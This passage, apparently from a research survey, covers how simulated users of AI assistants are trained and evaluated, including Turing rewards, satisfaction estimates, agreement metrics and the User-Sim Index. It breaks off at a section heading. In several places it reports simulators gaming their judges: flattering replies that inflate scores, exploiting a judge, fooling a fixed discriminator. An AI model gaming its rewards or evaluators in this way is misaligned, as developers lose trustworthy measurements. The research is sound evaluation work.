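Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six kinds of writing, including book reviews, Reddit advice and chats with assistants. A different judge scored how well each reply covered what the real person had said. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, and the best alternative averaged 10.4. On chats with assistants, HumanLM scored 6.1, against 5.8 for a model rewarded only for its replies and 2.5 for UserLM-8b. All of these scores are low, which means that even a good simulator usually fails to predict the particular thing a person says next.

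In a separate study, 111 people wrote their own replies to Reddit posts and then rated three simulated replies for similarity to their own. HumanLM's reply got the top rating from 41% of them, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two models. That is reasonable evidence that HumanLM captures opinions about personal dilemmas. Its advantage in imitating users of an assistant is much smaller.

A judge's score for similarity can rise while the imitation gets worse. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) reports this for a small model trained on everyday conversations. The judge compared each reply with the real one for similarity of meaning and completeness. The reward rose throughout training, but the average log-probability of the real replies fell from −3.56 (a perplexity of roughly 35) to −4.4 (roughly 80), and to −10.2 (roughly 27,000) when the model reasoned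 before replying. The model had learned to write long, accommodating replies full of needless affirmations, which the judge scored highly. Two human annotators compared 100 of its replies with the real ones and never preferred the model's.

Ordinary supervised training did far better, with a log-probability of −1.72 and a 47% win rate against the real replies. Gandhi and colleagues improved on it slightly by letting the model write a private thought z before the reply y, and rewarding the thought for making the real reply more probable. The total probability of y is an average over every possible thought, which nobody can compute, so they used the inequality

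log E[P(y | x, z)] ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)]

where x is the conversation and E is the average over thoughts. A program can estimate the right-hand side from a sample of thoughts, and raising it raises a lower bound on the left. This brought the log-probability to −1.24 and the win rate to almost 50%. Reasoning therefore helped when the reward was the probability of what people really said, and made matters worse when the reward was a judge's score.

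Gandhi and colleagues used a small model with 3 billion weights as their judge, and Wu and colleagues used a stronger one. HumanLM also kept its lead on the only dataset that a third judge scored. This makes outright exploitation of the judge less likely on that dataset, though all three judges could share the same faults.

A reward can also mislead when no judge is involved. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* (Wu and Khatua) describes a month that two of HumanLM's developers spent on training with replies written by other models. The reward, a numerical measure of similarity, rose steadily on 10,000 synthetic replies but barely moved on about 10,000 real ones, so a developer who tested only on synthetic replies would have concluded that the method worked. To find out why the results differed, they measured how predictable each kind of text was to Qwen3-8B, an open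 model. Text from GPT-4o-mini was nearly as predictable as Qwen's own, while people's replies were much less predictable and varied far more. Some people mocked the post they were answering, which the models hardly ever did.

### Rewarding a message that could pass as the user's

Matching one recorded reply, in wording or in meaning, still treats it as the only right answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward any message that the user could plausibly have written. After a round of supervised training, their simulator writes a message, and a judge compares it with the real one, using the user's earlier messages as a guide. The judge's score s runs from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

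reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so scores of 5, 6 and 7 earn the same. Wang and colleagues added this cap because early versions had learned to write messages that the judge considered more human than the real ones, which they took as a sign that the model was exploiting the judge.

They then recruited 360 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each participant saw a user's history and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated, and chose the one they thought was real. The table shows how often participants chose the simulated message. Each figure is based on 600 choices and has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

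| Training | Chats with assistants (%) | Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49 | 41 |
| Similarity reward, adapted from HumanLM | 50 | 52 |
| Turing reward | 57 | 50 |

The Turing reward beat both supervised training and the similarity reward on chats, but on Reddit it beat only supervised training. A perfect imitation would score 50%, since participants could only guess. Participants chose the simulated message over the user's real one 57% of the time, although the cap was supposed to prevent this. This suggests that the simulated message fitted their idea of the user better than the real one did.

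A score near 50% also doesn't prove that a message is indistinguishable from a real one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was generally better than the participants at picking out the real message, so people missed some differences. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the log-probability of the real message, as Gandhi and colleagues had done. This did worse than either judge-based reward, but they left out the supervised part of that method, so they didn't test it in full.

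Training with Turing rewards produces a model that can write convincingly as a particular person, given a sample of that person's messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would be useful for impersonation and fraud, and recommend watermarks and better detectors.

### Realism and control

A developer testing an assistant on tax questions needs a simulated user who asks about tax, mentions all the relevant facts, and still writes like a person. Developers can control what the simulated user says by supplying intents and personas. More detailed intents and personas leave the simulator less to make up, and an assistant model playing the user tends to recite a long specification.

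Kang and colleagues point out that a short persona, such as an age and an occupation, fits millions of people, so two runs with the same persona may produce people who contradict each other. In a dissertation, Kang instead has a base model write long first-person life stories in response to openings such as "Tell me about yourself", and puts one before the conversation. The story gives the simulated person a voice as well as facts, and keeps them more consistent.

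Real profiles often have gaps. *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* (Choi) describes training HumanLM with each of a profile's five sections hidden 60% of the time. This raised its score on Reddit advice by 15%. With only one section available, the model kept 86% to 90% of its full-profile score, and it did almost as well with just the section on communication style as with the complete profile.

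The most direct attempt to get both realism and control is UserLM-2.0, which Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, built by adding reinforcement learning to supervised training on WildChat. The simulator practises conversations of up to five user messages and receives

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies the intent it was given, repeats itself or slips into the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys. The judge has the full list of details, while the simulator has only a vaguer summary, so paraphrasing the summary adds little to the coverage score. Termination rewards the simulator for ending the conversation once it has conveyed everything and penalises it for ending earlier.

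The naturalness reward comes from a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. When Gul and colleagues trained the discriminator only once, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 updates by writing longer messages and fewer of them. They therefore retrained it every 25 updates on the simulator's latest conversations. With the retrained discriminator, 72% of conversations passed as human, compared with 42% without any naturalness reward, 14% when a prompted language model scored naturalness from 1 to 5, and 11% with a fixed discriminator.

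Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it has none of the quality faults, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the task, and goes undetected by at least one of three detectors.

| Simulator | Task conveyed (%) | Passes as human (%) | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| UserLM-2.0, supervised training only | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
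| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 is also cheap, at an estimated 11 cents per hundred valid conversations, compared with $205 for GPT-5.6-Sol. It was trained from a Llama assistant, despite the advice to start from a base model, and already outperformed UserLM-8b after supervised training alone. A base model is evidently not essential, but this comparison doesn't show which starting point is better, because the two simulators were trained on different selections of WildChat.

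Reinforcement learning improved control over UserLM-2.0 but made it somewhat less realistic. Its average score rose from 51% to 59% on Pangram, but fell from 25% to 9% on a discriminator trained specifically to recognise its conversations and from 51% to 36% on one trained on many simulators. The overall pass rate doesn't reflect this loss because passing requires fooling only one of the three detectors.

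Complicated tasks remain difficult for UserLM-2.0. When the intent contained seven separate pieces of information, 13% of its conversations were valid, compared with less than 1% for every earlier simulator and 82% for real users. It also used a median of 59 words to convey each piece, while people used 34. It had practised with only one assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, which was also used in the tests, so it may not respond as naturally to a much better or worse assistant.

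## Can a simulated user say how satisfied it is?

If a simulator only writes messages, the developer has to work out what the user thought of the answers. Suppose someone asks for a script that uses the tool awk, and the assistant writes one that uses grep instead. The user replies "ok that works" and asks how to run it every night. Naous and colleagues gave this exchange as an example to the model that labelled WildChat for *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. The correct label is a neutral reaction and a rating of 3 out of 5, because the assistant ignored part of the request. Only about 15% of the labelled turns contain any criticism or praise. For the rest, the developer needs a separate judge to estimate how satisfied the user was if the simulator only writes messages.

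Feedback buttons add little information. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of turns, while a language model detected sentiment in their messages in about 8% of turns, most of it negative.

The figures also depend on what counts as criticism. Naous and colleagues counted only explicit complaints and corrections. Liu, Zhang and Choi also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. Very little of it was praise, and some of the praise was for answering requests the assistant should have refused.

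### Rating the answer before replying

Naous and colleagues' simulators evaluate the assistant's latest answer before they write the user's next message. The assistant never sees this evaluation, which the researchers call a latent evaluation state. It has five parts:

- **Thought:** a first-person reaction to the answer, covering only what a user could notice at a glance, such as a missing section or the wrong format.
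- **Instruction followed:** yes, no or partially.
- **Rating:** a score from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (perfect).
- **Reaction:** critique, praise or neutral.
- **Feedback:** a summary of the critique or praise in two to five words, left empty if the reaction is neutral.

In one example, the simulated user asks for help building a browser extension that connects to a web app, and the assistant replies that it has no access to the interface. The simulator's hidden thought is that the assistant has misunderstood. It records that the assistant did not follow the instruction, gives a rating of 2, marks the reaction as critique, and summarises the feedback as "Misunderstood my setup". It then writes the message that the assistant will see, "try something different". Two turns later, the assistant gives useful advice about formatting a file. The simulator rates this answer 5, but its next message just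 asks for an example of a working file, so a judge that saw only that message could not tell that the user was very satisfied.

If c is the conversation so far, z the hidden evaluation and u the user's next message, the simulator models

P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) × P(u | z, c)

The first factor is the probability of an evaluation given the conversation, and the second is the probability of a message given the conversation and the evaluation. "Try something different" is far more likely after a score of 2 than after a 5, so a good evaluation should make the message easier to predict. The simulator writes the parts of the evaluation in order, and each depends on the ones before it. HumanLM, which Wu and colleagues built, also reasons before it replies, but about the user's beliefs, goals and emotions, whereas the hidden text here is about how well the assistant did.

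### Training and results

Real users leave no such evaluations in their chat logs, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write them. They filtered WildChat down to 135,901 conversations, removed 2,004 that appear in a test they used later, and set aside 4,000 for evaluation. Half of the evaluation conversations contain at least one critique, so criticism is much more common there than in WildChat as a whole.

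The researchers fine-tuned three base models from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. For comparison, they trained the same models to write messages without evaluations. As a second comparison, they prompted the assistant versions of Gemma and Gemini to play the user and give a rating. Every simulator received the user's intent.

In the table, the criticism score is an F1 score for whether the simulator criticises the assistant where the real user did. The correlations measure how closely the order of the simulator's ratings matches the order of Gemini's labels in one column and of real people's ratings in the other.

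| Simulator | Criticism (F1) | Perplexity | Correlation with Gemini's labels | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, prompted | 57.3 | 17.48 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 4B, trained on messages only | 72.1 | 4.05 | – | – |
| Gemma 4B, trained with evaluations | 69.3 | 3.65 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 12B, prompted | 67.1 | 13.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 12B, trained on messages only | 74.4 | 3.33 | – | – |
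| Gemma 12B, trained with evaluations | 73.0 | 3.13 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 27B, prompted | 72.4 | 15.26 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on messages only | 73.8 | 3.30 | – | – |
| Gemma 27B, trained with evaluations | 69.9 | 3.11 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 79.0 | – | 0.49 | – |

Training with evaluations lowered the simulators' perplexity on real users' messages at every size, but it did not improve the timing of their criticism. The simulators trained only on messages caught 59% to 62% of the real users' critiques, and those trained with evaluations caught 55% to 60%. Naous and colleagues suggest that thinking first makes a simulator more cautious about complaining. Both kinds also rarely complained when the real user hadn't, so an assistant tested on either would receive too little criticism.

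To find out which parts of the evaluation matter, the researchers trained versions of the 12-billion-weight simulator without some of them. A version that wrote only the rating had the best criticism score, 76.4, and the best correlation with Gemini's labels, 0.45. But its perplexity rose to 3.63, worse than that of the simulator trained only on messages. Its messages were also less like human ones, scoring 0.80 on a combined measure of ten features, including length, vocabulary and punctuation, where 1 is a perfect match. The version with all five parts scored 0.86. A developer who mainly wants ratings could reasonably leave out the thoughts, but one who needs realistic conversations should keep them.

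Leaving out the intent lowered the criticism score more, by 7 to 11 points depending on the size of the model. This makes sense, since it is harder to tell that a response falls short without knowing what the user wanted. But Gemini wrote each intent after reading the whole conversation, so some of the benefit of including it may come from hints about what the user said later.

### How good are the training labels?

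The ratings that the simulators learned to predict are Gemini's estimates of user satisfaction. Gemini had instructions to consider both the user's next message and the objective quality of the assistant's answer. When the user complained, the message was real evidence of dissatisfaction. But most messages contained neither criticism nor praise, so most of the ratings probably rest largely on Gemini's own assessment of the answer. Naous and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ratings that Gemini made without the next message, which would have shown how much the users' reactions contributed.

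The simulators also picked up some of Gemini's point of view. In the browser extension example, one of the thoughts that is supposed to be in the first person begins "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error". An annotator would describe an existing message this way, but the simulator had not yet written the message.

Gemini also classified whether each simulated message counted as criticism, and it was one of the simulators tested. Its lead in the table may therefore partly reflect agreement with itself. Even so, when Gemini rated answers without seeing the user's next message, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with its own labels. The 27-billion-weight simulator reached 0.45, which suggests it learned most of what Gemini can infer from the conversation alone.

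A user's next message is weak evidence of dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tested how well different methods could identify the messages that came straight after those answers. It scored each method by average precision, roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Guessing would score 17.8, the percentage of all messages that came straight after such an answer. GPT-5.1 scored 26 when it saw only the user's message, and 20 when it also saw the answer the user was responding to. The user's message added almost nothing for a small model trained for the task, which scored 33 with it and 32 from the assistant's answer alone.

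Some of their examples show why. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and asked for "5 more". The user had marked the ten as dissatisfying, but nothing in the second request shows that. Gemini is a different model and was given the whole conversation, so its labels for WildChat may be better than these scores suggest. Still, some of the ratings the simulators learned from must be wrong.

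### Comparison with people's own ratings

Naous and colleagues checked their simulators against real users' ratings in SimulatorArena, a set of 909 conversations in which people wrote documents or studied mathematics with an assistant and then rated it. The simulators rated every answer, and the researchers compared each conversation's average with the person's rating. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.40 for the trained simulators and 0.24 to 0.34 for the prompted Gemma models. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.4 means that if two users gave different ratings, the simulator gives a higher score to the conversation its user rated higher about 64% of the time.

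Training helped most with documents, where the 4-billion-weight model's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.27. On mathematics, no model improved by a statistically significant amount, and the largest did slightly worse than its prompted counterpart.

The trained simulators also did not improve with size. The 27-billion-weight version scored 0.383, about the same as the smallest at 0.384, while the prompted models improved steadily. By 27 billion weights, the advantage of training had shrunk to 0.04, which could easily be chance. The pattern was the same with Qwen2.5, another family of open models, whose trained simulators all scored between 0.39 and 0.40. Larger models should have done better if ability were the limit, so the limit more likely comes from the inferred labels or from inconsistency in people's own ratings. Naous and colleagues report no result for Gemini on these conversations,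 so a strong prompted model might match or beat their simulators at predicting real satisfaction.

The trained simulators do have practical advantages. They are small and write realistic messages, and their ratings are convenient as rewards for training an assistant because producing them takes almost no extra computation.

### Other ways to infer satisfaction

A developer can also have a model read the whole conversation after it ends. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, did this with 8,880 customer-service conversations, using the platform of their company, Dimension Labs. Customers had rated only about 6% of the conversations. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated at 0.65 with the ratings customers gave at the end of a chat. This is well above the 0.4 in SimulatorArena, though it is probably easier to tell whether a missing parcel has arrived than whether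 someone is happy with an essay.

GPT-4.1 also scored the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort separately. Adding these scores to the overall score did not improve the prediction of the customer's rating. The extra parts of the hidden evaluation did not improve the Gemma simulator's ratings either.

Hong and Potteiger then read the 83 conversations in which the model and the customer differed by at least two points. Most of the model's overestimates came from polite, fluent exchanges in which the agent never finished what the customer had asked for. When the model scored too low, the problem was usually still unresolved, but the customer was pleased with how the agent had handled it. Excluding these 83 conversations raises the correlation to 0.91, but that figure doesn't show how accurate the model would be on new conversations, because a developer can't identify the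 large disagreements without the customers' ratings.

The customers who left ratings also seem to have been happier than most. The model's average score was 3.62 for their conversations and 2.91 for everyone else's. If that difference is even roughly right, a simulator trained only on rated conversations would learn from an unrepresentative group.

A model that predicts satisfaction well may still predict related feelings poorly. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), five language models rated people's conversations with a robot. Their satisfaction ratings correlated with people's own at 0.18 to 0.65, depending on the model. For comfort, the correlation was negative for all five models, so they tended to give lower comfort ratings to people who had felt more comfortable.

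### Learning one person's standards

Some of the difficulty is that people use rating scales differently. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, using 6,474 answers that 90 Chinese users had rated while planning meals, gifts, trips or studies. Scores from judges built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.16 with the users' ratings. When the model also received a summary of the user's past ratings and requirements, the correlation rose to 0.37.

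Most of that improvement may come from knowing how generously each person rates. A much simpler method, which reused the person's rating of the most similar past answer, reached 0.35 without judging the new answer. But the full method was clearly better at finding dissatisfying answers, with an F1 score of 0.37 compared with 0.24.

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, avoided the problem of generosity by comparing ratings within a single conversation. Five volunteers chatted with AI characters and rated 5,133 turns. For each volunteer, the researchers trained a simulator to write messages. They also had a language model turn a sample of 50 rated turns into a personal scoring guide, which describes what that person rewards and dislikes, and what their reactions tend to mean. A separate judge, GPT-5.5, uses the guide to score the character's replies.

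The researchers tested the judge on pairs of turns that the same person had rated differently. With a general guide to good role-play, it put 48% of pairs in the right order, no better than guessing. With the personal guide it got 55% right, and adding the person's next message raised this to 61%. The next message therefore carries information about satisfaction, and it is more useful to a judge that has the personal guide. But accuracy varied widely between volunteers. The judge was right on 74% and 71% of pairs for two of them, and on only 53% to 54% for the other three.

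In this test, the volunteers wrote the next messages. When Zhu and colleagues used their method to compare 16 systems, the simulators wrote them instead. The volunteers did not rate all 16 systems, so it isn't known whether simulated reactions produce the same ranking the volunteers would have given.

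## How is agreement with real people measured?

Predicting individual verdicts, ranking assistants correctly and writing like a person are separate abilities, and a simulated user can be good at one and bad at another. A developer who is given a single agreement figure therefore needs to know which errors would not lower it. Researchers measure these abilities separately, and their methods usually differ between studies. Hu, Baumann and colleagues argue that tests of how faithfully language models simulate people are too fragmented to compare, so their benchmark, *SimBench*, combines 20 datasets.

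### Matching choices

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the simulator and the person make the same choice. This share can be misleadingly high when one choice is much more common than the other. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* used GPT-5 to pass or fail each interaction based on whether the paid participant had played the customer properly and answered the survey with care. As a check, one of the researchers independently labelled 51 interactions, and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 43 of them, or 84%. But the researcher had passed 40 of the 51, so a program that passed every interaction would have matched 78%.

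Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share that would match if both raters kept their own pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. GPT-5 passed 36 interactions and the researcher passed 40, so p_e is (36/51 × 40/51) + (15/51 × 11/51), or 0.617. With p_o at 0.843, kappa is 0.59, whereas the program that passed every interaction would get zero.

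Kappas from different datasets are hard to compare, because kappa depends on how often raters give each verdict. The same 84% match would give a kappa of 0.69 if both raters passed half the interactions, and 0.13 if both passed 90%. When people choose between two answers in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa adds little to the plain percentage.

GPT-5 wrongly failed six interactions and wrongly passed two, an imbalance that neither figure shows. The researchers kept only the interactions GPT-5 passed, so they probably threw out some genuine behaviour along with the careless work.

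### The human ceiling

People disagree with one another, so no simulator can match all of them. Suppose that on every item 80% of people prefer answer A. Two random people both choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. The best a predictor can do is always pick A, which matches a random person 80% of the time. This maximum is the human ceiling.

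A simulator that scores 75% on these items agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, but less often than a program that always picks the more popular answer. Exceeding human-human agreement therefore does not show that a simulator has better judgment than people, because it can raise its score by predicting the majority answer, while people only give their own opinions.

Human-human agreement doesn't determine the ceiling either. Two people would also agree 68% of the time if everybody agreed on 36% of the items and split evenly on the rest. In that case, no predictor could do better than 68%. Without knowing how disagreement is distributed across items, a developer can only say that the ceiling is between 68% and 80%.

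Estimating the highest agreement a simulated user could reach with people on an item takes several human judgments of that item, and a small number can mislead. Three raters choosing between two options always produce a majority, even when the population is evenly divided. In that case, the larger side gets 75% of the three votes on average, although the true ceiling is 50%.

AlpacaFarm's simulated raters matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as a further crowdworker did (66%). They may still have fallen well short of the best possible score. A perfect predictor could have matched that majority 66% of the time if the crowdworkers' disagreement was concentrated on some items, or up to 83% if it was spread over all of them.

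High agreement also isn't always what a developer wants. In the example where 80% of people prefer A, a simulator that chose A with 80% probability and B otherwise would reproduce the population's split, but it would agree with a randomly chosen person only 68% of the time. A simulator that always chose A would score 80% but show none of the disagreement among people.

If a simulator gives probabilities, a developer can check its calibration. Among comparisons in which it gives the left answer an 80% chance of being chosen, people should choose that answer about 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. If people choose the left answer half the time overall, a simulator that predicts 50% for every comparison is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answer people will prefer in any of them.

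### From verdicts to rankings

A developer usually wants to know which assistant is better, and the share of matching verdicts does not settle this. Suppose people prefer A to B in 55% of pairs. A noisy simulator copies people's verdicts but reverses 30% of them at random. It prefers A in

0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.52

or 52% of pairs. It agrees with people only 70% of the time, but it still puts A ahead. A biased simulator agrees with people 85% of the time, but all of its errors favour B. It takes 15 points from A, leaving 40%, and puts the wrong assistant ahead. This could happen if B wrote longer answers and the simulator liked length more than people do.

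The noisy simulator shrinks A's lead over an even split from five points to two, so the developer needs about six times as many comparisons to detect A's lead. Collecting more comparisons from the biased simulator only makes the wrong result look more certain, and the developer needs human verdicts to correct it.

When there are more than two assistants, or when the simulator gives ratings, researchers often report a rank correlation. Spearman's version ranks n things twice, once by the simulator's scores and once by people's, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each:

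ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Without ties, rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. It can be calculated for rankings of conversations or of assistants, and the two results can differ widely.

Adding a point to every simulated rating doesn't change the correlation between simulated and real ratings across conversations, so the correlation can't show that a simulator is too generous. It can also be high when the simulator can't tell two assistants apart. For example, if both assistants do well on recipes and badly on tax, a simulator that rated conversations by topic alone would still put them in roughly the right order.

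To calculate a correlation over assistants, researchers first average each assistant's scores, which cancels out much of the random error in individual ratings. But there are usually few assistants to rank. A simulator that puts four in random order has a one in 24 chance of getting a perfect correlation. Swapping either the best two or the worst two of five assistants gives a correlation of 0.9. With ten assistants, swapping the best two gives 0.99. A developer who adds five obviously weak assistants to a test can therefore raise the correlation without making the simulator any better at choosing between the strongest two.

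### Could the model replace one of the annotators?

Often the annotators disagree and there is no correct answer to compare the model's with. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) deals with this by treating the model as a possible replacement for a single annotator.

A researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both. The researcher repeats this for each annotator. The model beats an annotator if a statistical test shows that it does about as well or better, after an allowance for how much cheaper it is. It passes if it beats at least half of them. The test needs only a modest set of annotated examples, and researchers can also compare model judges by the average share of items on which each does at least as well as a person.

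This procedure requires the same annotators to label all the items, but in large collections different people usually label different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to such collections. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a fixed number of human labels for each, then replaces one label per item with the model's. This produces an all-human panel and a mixed panel for the same items. The model passes if members of the mixed panel agree with one another about as well as members of the all-human panel do, within a set margin. About 100 items are often enough, but measuring agreement within a panel requires at least two human labels per item. On a site such as Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own requests, most comparisons have only one label.

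Both tests compare the model with an ordinary annotator, which is an easier standard to meet than the human ceiling. On items where 80% of people prefer A, two annotators agree 68% of the time. Replacing one of them with a model that always picks A raises agreement to 80%, so the model passes easily. A model could also pass and still be biased, with most of its errors favouring the same assistant.

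### Telling real users from simulated ones

A message has no single correct version, so researchers often test simulated messages by asking people to pick out the real ones. Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. A judge chats with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a recent version in which judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular personality.

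According to InternetUA's *73% людей не розпізнали ШІ* (2026), another report on this study, each chat lasted five minutes, and the personality was a young introvert who spends all day online and writes in slang and short, unfinished sentences. Participants picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, GPT-4o 21%, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23%.

As with the simulator trained with Turing rewards, the ideal score for a simulated user is 50%. The judges who picked the model as the human 73% of the time could detect a difference but misread it, probably because the model fitted their idea of a person chatting online better than the real participants did. A developer who treats the highest score as the best will select for that stereotype. Judges also sometimes picked ELIZA, a very crude program, so a score above zero means little.

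The result depends on who judges. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. It reports 72,191 tests on answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, in six tasks that included conversation and word association. An AI judge may notice regularities that people miss, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the Turing-reward simulator. Some of those regularities may not matter. For example, a simulator that always puts two spaces after a full stop is easy to detect, but an assistant would probably treat it like any other user. A simulator might also write exactly as a person would and still accept every wrong answer.

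### The User-Sim Index

Researchers can also count specific things that users do. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of having a language model score simulated conversations in *Eval4Sim*, because they find the scores opaque and only loosely related to observable behaviour. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* introduces the User-Sim Index, which uses word lists and pattern matching for four of its six parts.

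| Part | Some of the things counted |
|---|---|
| D1, communication style | Words per message; messages of one or two words; "please", "thanks" and "sorry"; long dashes, as a sign of formal writing |
| D2, information pattern | Words in the opening message; order numbers and email addresses; the share of all the user's words that come in the first two messages |
| D3, clarification | "Maybe" and "not sure"; "definitely"; "what do you mean?"; pushback such as "you already asked" |
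| D4, reaction to errors | "Frustrated" and "ugh"; "useless" and "unacceptable"; changes of plan marked by "instead" |

For each count, the researchers compare the simulator's average, M, with the human average, H, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal averages score 100, even when both are zero. Polite words appear in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, so the score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. Each part's score is the average of the scores for its counts.

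The formula depends on the ratio between M and H, so small differences in rare behaviour can change the score a lot. People use words such as "definitely" in 1% of their messages. A simulator that uses them in 2% scores 67, and one that never uses them scores zero. Word lists also miss tone, so "Thanks for nothing" counts as polite.

The fifth part measures whether the assistant succeeds as often with simulated users as with real ones. The researchers sort the tasks into bins by difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error:

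ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the assistant's success rates with simulated and real users. Suppose half the tasks are moderately difficult and half are hard. With real users, the assistant completes 70% of the moderate tasks and 40% of the hard ones, while with simulated users it completes 80% and 30%. The overall success rate is 55% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.10.

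The simulated users in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) overestimated the assistant's success rate with real people on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest. They also represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English less well than other groups. A calibration error calculated over everyone would not reveal this difference, or errors that cancel out within a bin. For example, the assistant might complete 60% of the tasks in a bin with both simulated and real users, but not the same tasks.

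The last part compares answers to a survey about the conversation, covering whether the task succeeded, how efficient and human-like the assistant was, and whether the customer would use it again. The researchers convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and take the mean absolute error, MAE, which is the average distance between the simulator's answers and people's. The index is the plain average of the six parts:

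USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

Three separate groups of participants carried out the same 165 tasks. The groups score 92.9 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scores 76.0. A simulator could score higher than the groups without being more humanlike than the participants, although the paper describes agreement between people as a natural ceiling. Suppose the three groups use polite words in 12%, 15% and 18% of messages. Their average Dice score against one another is 87. A simulator that uses polite words in 15% of messages averages 93 against the three groups, because its rate is in the middle of theirs.

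The human score on the survey part, 97.4, is surprisingly high for people who had separate conversations and rated them on coarse scales. If the researchers calculated it from group averages, it isn't comparable with the simulators' scores, which they calculated task by task.

The researchers also tested five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant instead of GPT-5.2. Their ranking stayed the same except that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini swapped places, giving a rank correlation of 0.9. This is some evidence that the index measures the simulator more than the assistant, though five simulators is a small sample.

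### Can a simple program score well?

The four behavioural parts compare averages, so a program could match these without understanding the conversation. It could send stock phrases of the right length, with "please" in 15% of them and "definitely" in 1%, whatever the assistant had just written. If it scored 95 on each part, it would do slightly better than the three groups of people, who average 91.7 when compared with one another.

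The other two parts of the index provide only limited protection. Suppose the assistant never completed a task with this program, and the program's survey answers scored 74 for closeness to people's, about the same as a typical language model's. The assistant succeeds 63.6% of the time with real users, so the calibration error would be 0.636 and the outcome score about 36. The index would be (4 × 95 + 36 + 74) / 6, or about 82, higher than any of the 31 language models scored.

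Researchers also sometimes report the behavioural parts without the others. Wizwand's *User Simulation Behavioral Alignment on tau2-bench Retail + Airline (test)*, a page that collects published results, has entries from May 2026 with a separate average for D1 to D4. People score 93.4 on that average.

This weakness casts much more doubt on high scores than on low ones. If a language model that nobody tuned for the index uses polite words three times as often as people do, that is a real difference. But a high score becomes weak evidence once developers choose or train simulators to match the counts.

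A harder test is whether the simulator reacts to how good the assistant is. For Google Research's *ConvApparel*, people talked to both a good and a deliberately bad assistant. The researchers then trained a simulator only on the conversations with the good assistant and had it talk to the bad one. A realistic simulator should show more frustration and less satisfaction with the bad assistant, as the people did. A program that sent stock phrases at fixed rates would fail this test because it would be equally polite to both assistants.

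## How closely do simulated users match real ones?

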